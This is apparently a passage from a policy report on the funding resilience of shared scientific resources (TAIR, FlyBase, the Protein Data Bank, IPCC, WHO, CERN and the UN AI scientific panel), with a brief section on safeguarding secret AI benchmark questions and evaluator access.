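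TAIR's staff first asked for voluntary sponsorship, and by July 2010 two agricultural companies and a research institute had signed up. The staff later concluded that voluntary payments always bring in less than compulsory ones and reward free riders. Meanwhile the NSF and a British research council funded Araport, a new website meant to combine data from many independent groups. But Araport did not replace TAIR's curators and took most of its curated gene descriptions from TAIR.

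In 2013 TAIR's last four staff members founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, to run the database on subscriptions. *How to sustain OA databases* (2009) had quoted a warning that fees were "effectively unworkable" for TAIR, because the scientists who used the data also supplied it and would share less if they had to pay. Eric Lyons, a plant biologist commenting on TAIR's 2009 announcement, said taxpayers would still pay, through many researchers' grants instead of one, with more paperwork for everyone.

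### What subscribers pay and what they get

Phoenix bases its prices on use. It multiplied the income TAIR needed by each institution's estimated share of all visits, then gave larger subscribers a discount. Universities now fall into four price tiers, from fewer than 1,000 paid page views a year to 10,000 or more, and companies pay according to their revenue (TAIR). An individual gets 50 free units a year, enough to open 50 gene pages or download two of the newest data files. According to TAIR's *Individual Subscription FAQ*, the next 300 units cost $500, or $200 for a first purchase. Teachers and institutions in poorer countries can ask for free access.

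Subscribers see new data as soon as curators add it. After a year, TAIR releases it to everyone under a licence that allows reuse and puts a copy in Zenodo, a public repository. The delay gives laboratories a reason to pay while keeping the older data open. If Phoenix closed, a successor could start from the public copy and would have to recover or redo only about the last year of work.

Within a year of the change, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 a year, a little over half of the NSF's $1.6 million. The shares of income below are from 2015:

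| Type of subscriber | Share of income | Subscribers in October 2015 | Subscribers in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and other nonprofits | 55% | 146, plus 4 consortia | 220, plus 10 consortia |
| National governments | 27% | 2 | 1 |
| Companies | 16% | 10 | 5 |
| Individuals | 2% | 240 | 517 |

If one government paid the whole 27% and the subscribers within each other group paid equal amounts, the concentration index would be about 0.08, equivalent to 13 equal funders, compared with one previously. By 2025 the number of national subscribers had fallen from two to one and the number of companies had halved, but TAIR was still running. A cut in government research funding could still affect many subscribers at once, because many universities depend on it. Reiser, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *Recent major changes to TAIR*, acknowledge that TAIR still needs a well-funded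 research system. Intellispect's *Phoenix Bioinformatics Corporation*, a profile based on tax filings, shows that the whole nonprofit spent $2.1 million in 2022 and took in $1.9 million.

Most users appear to have lost little, based on the early figures. Visits to TAIR in comparable autumn weeks fell by 2.3% between 2013 and 2015. The number of people contributing gene annotations rose from 97 to 123 in the first year of academic subscriptions, contrary to the 2009 warning. But only about half of the internet addresses that visited TAIR in September 2015 belonged to subscribing institutions. Visit counts also miss some of the harm, because a student who reaches the free limit after a few pages still counts as a visitor.

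TAIR's slower work affects all its users. In 2026 Reiser and colleagues reported that curation was still slower than at the peak of NSF funding. TAIR also had no grant for its recent revision of the Arabidopsis reference genome, so it relied on more than 100 volunteer scientists and finished over a year late.

Few databases could copy this model. TAIR had tens of thousands of users worldwide and no rival for its curated data. A new database that charged from the start might never attract enough users to pay for it.

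### FlyBase and the Harvard grant

FlyBase does similar work on the genes of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, and The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team* reports that more than 4,000 laboratories use it. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had paid for it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard, which shared the money with teams at Indiana University, the University of New Mexico and the University of Cambridge in Britain. The latest grant was worth more than $2 million a year and should have lasted until January 2029.

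In May 2025 the US government cancelled FlyBase's grant along with more than $2 billion of other funding for Harvard. The four FlyBase teams all lost their money at once, even though they were at four universities in two countries, because they depended on the same grant, The Harvard Crimson reported.

Harvard kept paying its FlyBase staff for a few months, then refused to continue and laid off all eight. In Britain, the University of Cambridge warned in an emergency appeal, *Drosophila Genetic Database*, that updates would stop after July 2025 because the grant had paid five curators based there.

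The rescue money came from many places. European laboratories, the Wellcome Trust and the university supported the Cambridge team. Indiana used a professor's reserve funds and extra money that its fly stock centre had received from another part of NIH, the agency that cancelled the main grant. American donors had given about $150,000 by the autumn, less than a month's worth of the old grant, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. In October, FlyBase (2025) announced that it could keep running for another year and thanked its donors, including the Navigation Fund.

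FlyBase had trouble accepting some of the money it was offered. Some research grants forbid donations but allow scientists to pay service fees, and FlyBase had no working system for invoices. It had once collected user fees through Harvard, but the cancellation ended that too. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *FlyBase needs your help!* attributed the need for separate appeals in Europe and America to new barriers to international funding. A database that can already invoice from two countries would lose much less time in such a crisis.

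A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that cancelling Harvard's funding was unconstitutional, but FlyBase received nothing at first. By March 2026 NHGRI had restored the money for the American teams, though not for Cambridge, whose curators had added most of the new data. FlyBase now asks laboratories to give $250 a year for each fly researcher they employ, and warns that the database will otherwise be "frozen in its current state". If five curators cost an assumed $100,000 each, laboratories would have to pay for 2,000 researchers. TAIR's experience suggests that many will not pay voluntarily. Still, FlyBase published a new release in June 2026.

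Other databases would suffer if FlyBase stopped adding data. Virtual Fly Brain is a database of the fly's nervous system, and its *FlyBase Funding* (2026) explains that its records of genes and fly stocks come from FlyBase. Virtual Fly Brain has secure funding from the Wellcome Trust, but that money can't replace the data that the curators in Cambridge supply.

FlyBase plans to merge by 2028 into the Alliance of Genome Resources, which combines databases for several laboratory species. Sharing software should save money. But NHGRI also funds the Alliance, so the merger alone would leave FlyBase's data dependent on the institute that stopped funding it in 2025.

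Restored funding also doesn't bring back staff who have left. FlyBase's October 2025 update listed six long-serving people who had left. *Sustainability during instability* (Imker, 2025) studied nine long-lived life science databases that had received US federal money and found that their staff expected a closure to leave the field short of expertise for years. Some had already taken time from their normal work to deal with funding problems.

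### One protein archive, several governments

The Protein Data Bank holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, which researchers use to study diseases and design drugs. In 2024 it held more than 227,000 experimentally determined structures. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* says the archive also supplied the training data for AlphaFold2, the AI system that predicts protein structures.

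A scientist who works out a structure submits it through OneDep, software that the centres share. OneDep usually sends it to the centre for the scientist's region. A curator there checks the structure against the experimental data and standard rules, and the finished entry joins the common archive. The archive is updated every week, and partners keep copies on their own sites, as *The RCSB Protein Data Bank* describes. Anyone may use the data free for any purpose. Most research funders and journals require scientists to deposit their structures, so the archive does not depend on voluntary submissions for new material.

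An international agreement, renewed in 2021, governs the partnership. Xu, Velankar and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the launch of Protein Data Bank China as an Associate Member*, describe an advisory committee with an independent chair, outside scientists and a representative of each centre. The American centre, based at Rutgers University, has the formal job of keeping the main archive. But every centre runs its own copy of OneDep and raises its own money:

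| Centre | Funders | New structures handled in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Science Foundation, NIH, Department of Energy | 7,020 (43%) |
| Europe | European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Wellcome Trust, EU, British research councils, NIH | 4,811 (29%) |
| Japan | Japan Science and Technology Agency | 4,214 (26%) |
| China | Unclear | 297 (2%) |

The list of funders comes from *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*, and some may have changed since. If income were split in the same proportions as the work, the concentration index would be 0.34, about the same as for three equal funders. The centres are not fully independent, because NIH has helped fund both the European and American ones. It also funds a partner archive for nuclear magnetic resonance data.

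The Protein Data Bank has no single budget. The NSF has committed $22 million to the American centre since March 2024, according to HigherGov. *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* says this funding round will last five years, so the NSF's share averages at least $4.4 million a year, before the other two agencies' contributions. If every centre spent the same amount per structure, the whole archive would cost more than $10 million a year.

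### If the American centre closed

The existing structures would survive because the partners have copies and the licence lets them carry on. The European and Japanese centres could also accept new structures through their own copies of OneDep. The partners would need to agree on a new keeper for the main archive, which they could do through their existing charter and committee.

The other centres could not immediately replace the American curators. In 2022 they handled 9,324 structures, and taking over the American share would have increased their work by 75%. If they could handle only 20% more, the backlog would grow by about 5,200 structures a year. Users would also lose the American website's search and teaching tools unless somebody rebuilt them, and the team that maintains OneDep might lose programmers.

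The Chinese centre joined in February 2022, and its two curators trained remotely before spending two months in Osaka with the Japanese team. The American and European centres took on some of Japan's work during that time. By the end of the year, the new curators had handled 297 structures, about a tenth of China's output. Partners can therefore train replacement curators within a year, but only while they have experienced people to teach them.

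China's entry also shifted some of the cost to the country creating much of the work. Chinese scientists produced about 65% of Asia's new structures in 2022, and the Japanese centre had to process most of them. A government has a practical reason to pay for a centre when its own scientists need somewhere to deposit their results, so free-riding is less tempting than it is for most public goods.

### Secret questions and unreleased models

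The Protein Data Bank's approach suits records that anyone may see, including those of AI incident databases. A benchmark maintainer could likewise give partners copies of its software, past scores and retired questions. But questions still in use must stay secret, and each extra private copy gives someone another chance to leak or steal them.

A maintainer could back up secret questions by encrypting them and splitting the key among three custodians, so that any two could rebuild it together but one alone could not. Suppose the maintainer and each partner or custodian independently has a 1% chance a year of a leak and a 10% chance of closing:

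| Backup | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of losing the questions in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| Full copies at two partners | 3% | 0.1% |
| Encrypted copy with a split key | 1.03% | 0.3% |

The split key gives nearly all the protection of full copies and adds almost no risk of a leak. The custodians should depend on different funders and governments. They also need a legal right to hand the questions to a successor. Epoch AI could not give that right for FrontierMath without OpenAI's permission.

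No backup can preserve access to an unreleased model, because a developer's agreement with one evaluator doesn't cover another. Governments also classify some tests for weapons and cyberattacks and will share them only with close allies, if at all. A partner institute would have to negotiate access and security clearances while the first evaluator was still working. The two could then run some tests side by side, as the Japanese centre did when it trained China's curators, so the partner's staff would know how to do the work if the first evaluator lost its funding.

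TAIR's subscription model transfers less well to AI safety evaluation. Plant biologists can still use most year-old gene data, but a safety report is worth much less to the public once the developer has replaced the model. An evaluator would also have only a few frontier developers to charge, and those are the companies it tests. It could publish its safety findings immediately and sell older, detailed results to insurers or researchers, but TAIR's customers pay because they need the newest data.

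## Intergovernmental science when a large member leaves: IPCC, WHO and CERN

Intergovernmental scientific organisations differ in how much they require their members to pay. Members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research on climate change, choose how much to give. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) owe dues set by a formula, but most of its money comes from voluntary contributions. Members of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, fund most of its budget under a treaty, each according to its national income. In January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO and announced that it was leaving the IPCC. It had been the largest government donor to both.

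### The IPCC's cash and its unpaid work

Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the IPCC's operating budget at about $9 million a year. Most of this comes from voluntary payments to a trust fund, which mainly helps people from poorer countries attend meetings.

The IPCC's budget is small because others do much of the work. Scientists write the reports without pay. If 600 authors each gave 300 hours, at an assumed $100 an hour, their time would be worth $18 million, or two years of the cash budget. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, pays the salary of the IPCC's secretary, and the UN Environment Programme pays the deputy's. Governments also host the technical support units that organise the authors' work, such as those in China and France for the physical science report.

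A government can therefore withdraw its money, its experts or its support unit. The trust fund's accounts show only the first of these losses.

### How other donors replaced American money in 2017

IPCC (2025) lists each donor's cash contributions to the panel since 1989. The United States gave 1.96 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2016, 45% of the total. In 2017, the first year of Donald Trump's first presidency, it gave nothing. Total contributions still rose, from CHF 4.38 million to CHF 4.62 million, because the other donors increased theirs by 91%. Britain, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland accounted for about two thirds of that increase.

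These figures slightly overstate the recovery, because the IPCC counts some pledges in the year a donor announces them. More than CHF 700,000 of the 2017 total arrived later, and cash receipts probably fell that year. But France then promised CHF 4.66 million for 2019 to 2022, which alone replaced almost 60% of the former American contribution in each of those years. The United States resumed small payments in 2018 and gave at least CHF 1.3 million a year from 2021.

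The episode left the IPCC with more varied funding. Its concentration index fell from 0.22 in 2016 to 0.11 in 2024, and its effective number of funders rose from 4.5 to 8.7. By that measure, it was better placed to cope when the United States stopped paying again.

### Why nobody filled the gap in 2025

The second American exit began before the official announcement. In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped its delegation from attending an IPCC meeting in China, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. It also ended its financial support and nominated no authors. The presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed the IPCC among dozens of organisations the country would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. The IPCC replied that no formal withdrawal was necessary, since participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN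 or the WMO. The United States could therefore return under a later president without negotiating terms.

This time other donors did not make up the difference and gave about as much as they had the year before. In 2024 they gave CHF 3.84 million and the United States gave CHF 1.45 million. In 2025 the IPCC received CHF 3.8 million in total, according to the preliminary figures in IPCC (2026).

The concentration index could not have predicted this, because it does not show whether the remaining funders will give more when one leaves. The other funders were also less dependable than one would expect from their number. The European Union contributed CHF 3.1 million in 2023 but about CHF 40,000 in 2024, so IPCC income had already fallen sharply before the United States left. In 2025 the United States was cutting support for many international bodies at once, all of which could ask the same European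 governments for help.

The IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025 and covered the shortfall from its reserves, which fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. Its staff have worked out how long the rest would last if contributions stayed at the 2025 level:

| Plan | Expected spending in 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, with all meetings in person | CHF 9.8 million | Reserves run out by the end of 2028 |
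| Many meetings online, less translation | CHF 7.1 million | CHF 3.7 million left at the end of 2029 |
| All meetings online, no translation or printing | CHF 3.1 million | CHF 12.5 million left at the end of 2029 |

To work normally without drawing down its reserves, the IPCC would need average contributions of more than twice the 2025 level. At its March 2026 meeting, South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden promised to raise its own by 150%, according to IISD's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Based on the two countries' recent payments, these promises would add about CHF 250,000 a year, or 17% of what the United States gave in 2024. By mid-2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, PINA reported.

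The scientific work has suffered less than the finances. Inside Climate News reported that about 50 Americans were still taking part as authors or reviewers in the spring. Its article *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* describes how five Americans writing a report on cities have used philanthropic money to travel to meetings. Replacing a support unit is harder than paying for travel, and the United States was supposed to co-host one with Malaysia for the report on reducing emissions. The IPCC's revised 2025 budget set aside CHF 900,000 for the Malaysian unit from gifts that several governments had made for that purpose, including American money from 2023 and 2024.

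### Money the IPCC could not spend

By the autumn of 2026, the IPCC was in danger more from disagreement among its members than from a lack of money. The members were split over when to publish the next three major reports, and the IPCC can't adopt a budget unless every member accepts it.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three reports by 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya were among those who resisted (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They argued that a longer schedule would protect scientific quality and give countries with few experts time to review the drafts. A budget has to specify which meetings happen in which year, so agreeing to one could mean conceding the dates.

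A week of IPCC talks in Addis Ababa in October ended without a timetable or a budget, leaving what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting calls a "serious funding crisis". The IPCC still had reserves, but the secretariat may not use its money for everyday work or meetings without an agreed budget, according to Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate whose account appears in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. At those talks, governments approved a partial budget for 2027. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had told Inside Climate News in the spring that he felt no "existential angst" about funding, but by December he was using the word "existential" and called the result of the talks a "severe compromise".

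The agreement lets work continue, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, said this would be "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March.

Reserves can help an organisation survive the loss of a donor, but only if its members can agree to spend them. Paying more does not give a country more say. Saudi Arabia has given the IPCC CHF 16,500 since 1989, with nothing since 2010, and Norway has given CHF 9.7 million, but their consent counts equally. This equality is useful because poorer countries would have less reason to trust reports that the richest donors controlled. It also means that new donors could not have prevented the crisis.

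The December talks also showed that meeting online, the cheapest plan, can make it hard for some governments to take part. More than 30 African governments had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make an online meeting difficult for them, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. The IPCC could probably survive for years by meeting only online, but it would then be harder to describe its conclusions as the agreed view of the world's governments.

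### Dues and gifts at the World Health Organization

WHO members owe dues, called assessed contributions, under a formula based mainly on national income. The United States had the largest share, 22%, but dues had long provided less than a fifth of the WHO's money. The rest was voluntary gifts from governments, foundations and other donors, mostly earmarked for particular purposes such as eradicating polio.

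The United States contributed about $1.28 billion to the WHO in 2022 and 2023, roughly a sixth of the organization's income. Less than a fifth of that contribution was dues, so the American departure cost the WHO much more than the dues alone. The loss fell unevenly because American gifts had supported specific programmes, and the director-general could not simply move other donors' earmarked money to the programmes that lost most.

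Trump ordered the US withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The WHO had proposed a core budget of $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027, which its members cut by 21% to $4.2 billion. The organization had 9,401 posts in January 2025 and expected to lose 2,371 of them, about a quarter, by June 2026. It also halved its senior management team.

At the same time, the members agreed to raise their dues by 20%. This was the second step of a 2022 plan for dues to eventually cover half of the core budget, so it was not simply a response to the American exit. The increase was worth about $90 million a year from the remaining members. American support had averaged about $640 million a year, including about $130 million in dues. The increase replaced about a seventh of what the WHO had lost, though the new money has the advantage that no donor can earmark it.

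The WHO had no means of making the United States pay its dues. The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country first met its financial obligations for the current year. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million of dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. The WHO can suspend the vote of a member that falls behind, but this gives a government that is already leaving little reason to pay.

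### CERN's bill and its way out

CERN's convention ties each member's payment to its net national income, averaged over recent years. The calculation is simple:

contribution = the members' total bill × the country's income ÷ the combined income of all members

Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's member contributions. For example, if its average national income is €3 trillion, the members' combined income is €15 trillion, and their total bill is CHF 1.2 billion, Germany's share is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, and it owes CHF 240 million. If German income then fell by 10% while the others' stayed the same, its share would drop to 2.7 ÷ 14.7, or 18.4%, and its bill to about CHF 220 million. A recession can therefore reduce Germany's bill, but a research minister who has lost interest in particle physics can reduce it only by persuading the other members to shrink the whole budget.

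A member can leave CERN by giving written notice. Its membership normally ends at the close of the following financial year, so it keeps paying for at least a year. It also gives up its claim on decades of investment, because only states that were still members would share any surplus assets if CERN closed.

CERN's members would also lose benefits by leaving. Their companies have an advantage in competing for its contracts, and their citizens get most of its permanent jobs. But CERN's scientific results are free to everyone, and physicists from non-member countries, including the United States, work on its experiments.

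In May 2009, Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN by the end of 2010 and spend the money on other research. Austria was paying about €20 million a year, which was 2.2% of CERN's budget but about 70% of what Austria spent on membership of international research organisations. Physicists organised a petition, and Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled Hahn less than two weeks after the announcement. Some Austrian scientists would have lost influence and job opportunities if the country had left, and the notice period gave them time to object.

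Spain left CERN in 1969, largely because of the cost, and returned in 1983. Britain considered leaving in the mid-1980s, when a government review recommended staying but paying a quarter less. So the treaty makes a sudden exit unlikely, but a government that cares enough about the savings can still leave. CERN has never lost a member nearly as important to it as the United States was to the IPCC.

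### Predictable payments and costly exits

A formula sets in advance what each member owes, so payments are predictable as long as a country remains a member. Any member that pays less is visibly in debt. The IPCC has no such formula. In March 2026 the Netherlands suggested using the UN's scale of assessments, which divides up the UN's own budget, as a guide.

Under that scale, China would owe about 20% of the CHF 8.8 million that the IPCC expected to spend in 2026, or around CHF 1.8 million. China gave CHF 17,940 in 2024, though it also hosts a support unit and has hosted meetings. The United States would owe 22%, or CHF 1.9 million, but would presumably refuse to pay.

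Governments seem more willing to pay a share of an agreed budget than to give voluntarily. In June 2025, nearly 200 countries agreed to raise the core budget of the UN's climate treaty secretariat by 10%, to €81.5 million for two years, according to Abnett's *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*. China's contribution rose under the deal. That year, the IPCC's remaining donors gave it no more than before. The comparison is imperfect, since a country can agree to a budget and then pay late, but many of the same governments were responding to the same member's absence in both cases.

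Leaving hurts a country only if it loses something it wants. The WHO sets members' dues by formula, but the United States could leave with its dues unpaid and still benefit when the WHO contains an outbreak elsewhere. CERN also sets contributions by formula, and it reserves some benefits for members. The Protein Data Bank keeps its partners because each pays for a centre that its own scientists use.

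The size of the largest member matters as much as the rules. If a member with share s leaves and the others want to keep the budget unchanged, their payments must rise by s/(1 − s):

| Departure | Share lost | Increase needed from the others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States from IPCC funding, 2017 | 45% | 81% | The others gave or pledged 91% more |
| United States from IPCC funding, 2025 | 27% | 38% | The others gave about the same as before |
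| United States from the WHO, dues only | 22% | 28% | The others accepted a planned 20% increase |
| Austria from CERN, 2009 | 2.2% | 2.2% | Austria stayed |

If Germany left CERN, the other members would have to pay 25% more. The treaty would give them at least a year to arrange this, and no single country could block a new budget because CERN's council decides by majority vote. The IPCC's members responded best to the largest loss in the table and worst to a smaller one, which suggests that goodwill can work very well but is unreliable.

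### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN now has a body for assessing the science of AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. UN bodies selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years, unpaid and in a personal capacity, as the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* specifies, and produce an annual report.

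The United States did not block the resolution that set up the panel but opposed the appointments. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the idea of the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Two of the panel's 40 members come from the United States, so the panel, like the IPCC, has American experts without American government support.

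Nobody has promised the UN's scientific panel on AI its own budget. The General Assembly asked the secretary-general to support it "within existing resources", and it borrows staff from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, when the panel's first report was due. António Guterres, the secretary-general, replied that he was sure of finding funds for a purpose of global interest and that members had an obligation to pay their dues.

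Having three hosts offers less protection than it seems to, because one funder's decisions can affect more than one of them. The digital office belongs to the UN secretariat, and the United States is responsible for 22% of the dues that fund the secretariat's regular budget. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, which would remove about 8% of that agency's budget. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes UN bodies competing over responsibilities as donations shrink. A host that has to cut jobs could recall the staff it lent in order to protect its own work, even if nobody decided to close the panel.

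The cost is probably small. At $350,000 per person, the Institute for Progress's figure for CAISSI, a secretariat of ten would cost $3.5 million a year. A few interested governments could easily cover that through a trust fund, ideally with two or three years' costs in reserve. Britain already pays for the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which does similar work.

The panel resembles the IPCC more than it does WHO or CERN. Unpaid experts write its reports with help from borrowed staff, and every country can read the results whether or not it contributes, so a government that objects loses nothing by leaving. A formula for dues would make the panel's income steadier, but it would not give the United States a reason to pay. CERN's approach would be difficult to copy because the panel publishes everything and has little to reserve for its members. That approach might suit a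 joint testing laboratory better, since it could offer paying governments staff posts, computing time or early access to results.

The AI panel has one clear advantage over the IPCC, which is that a single government has less power to block it. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and must all agree on its budget. The AI panel's members act in their own names, and the General Assembly could appoint them by majority vote, so American opposition did not stop the work. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

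The UN Scientific Panel on AI is independent of governments, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Outside funding would make that question more pressing, especially if it came from a company or from a foundation that holds shares in AI companies.

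Minkara notes that the members' terms run until 11 February 2029. The next American president takes office only three weeks before then, so the panel will probably spend almost its whole first term without American government support.
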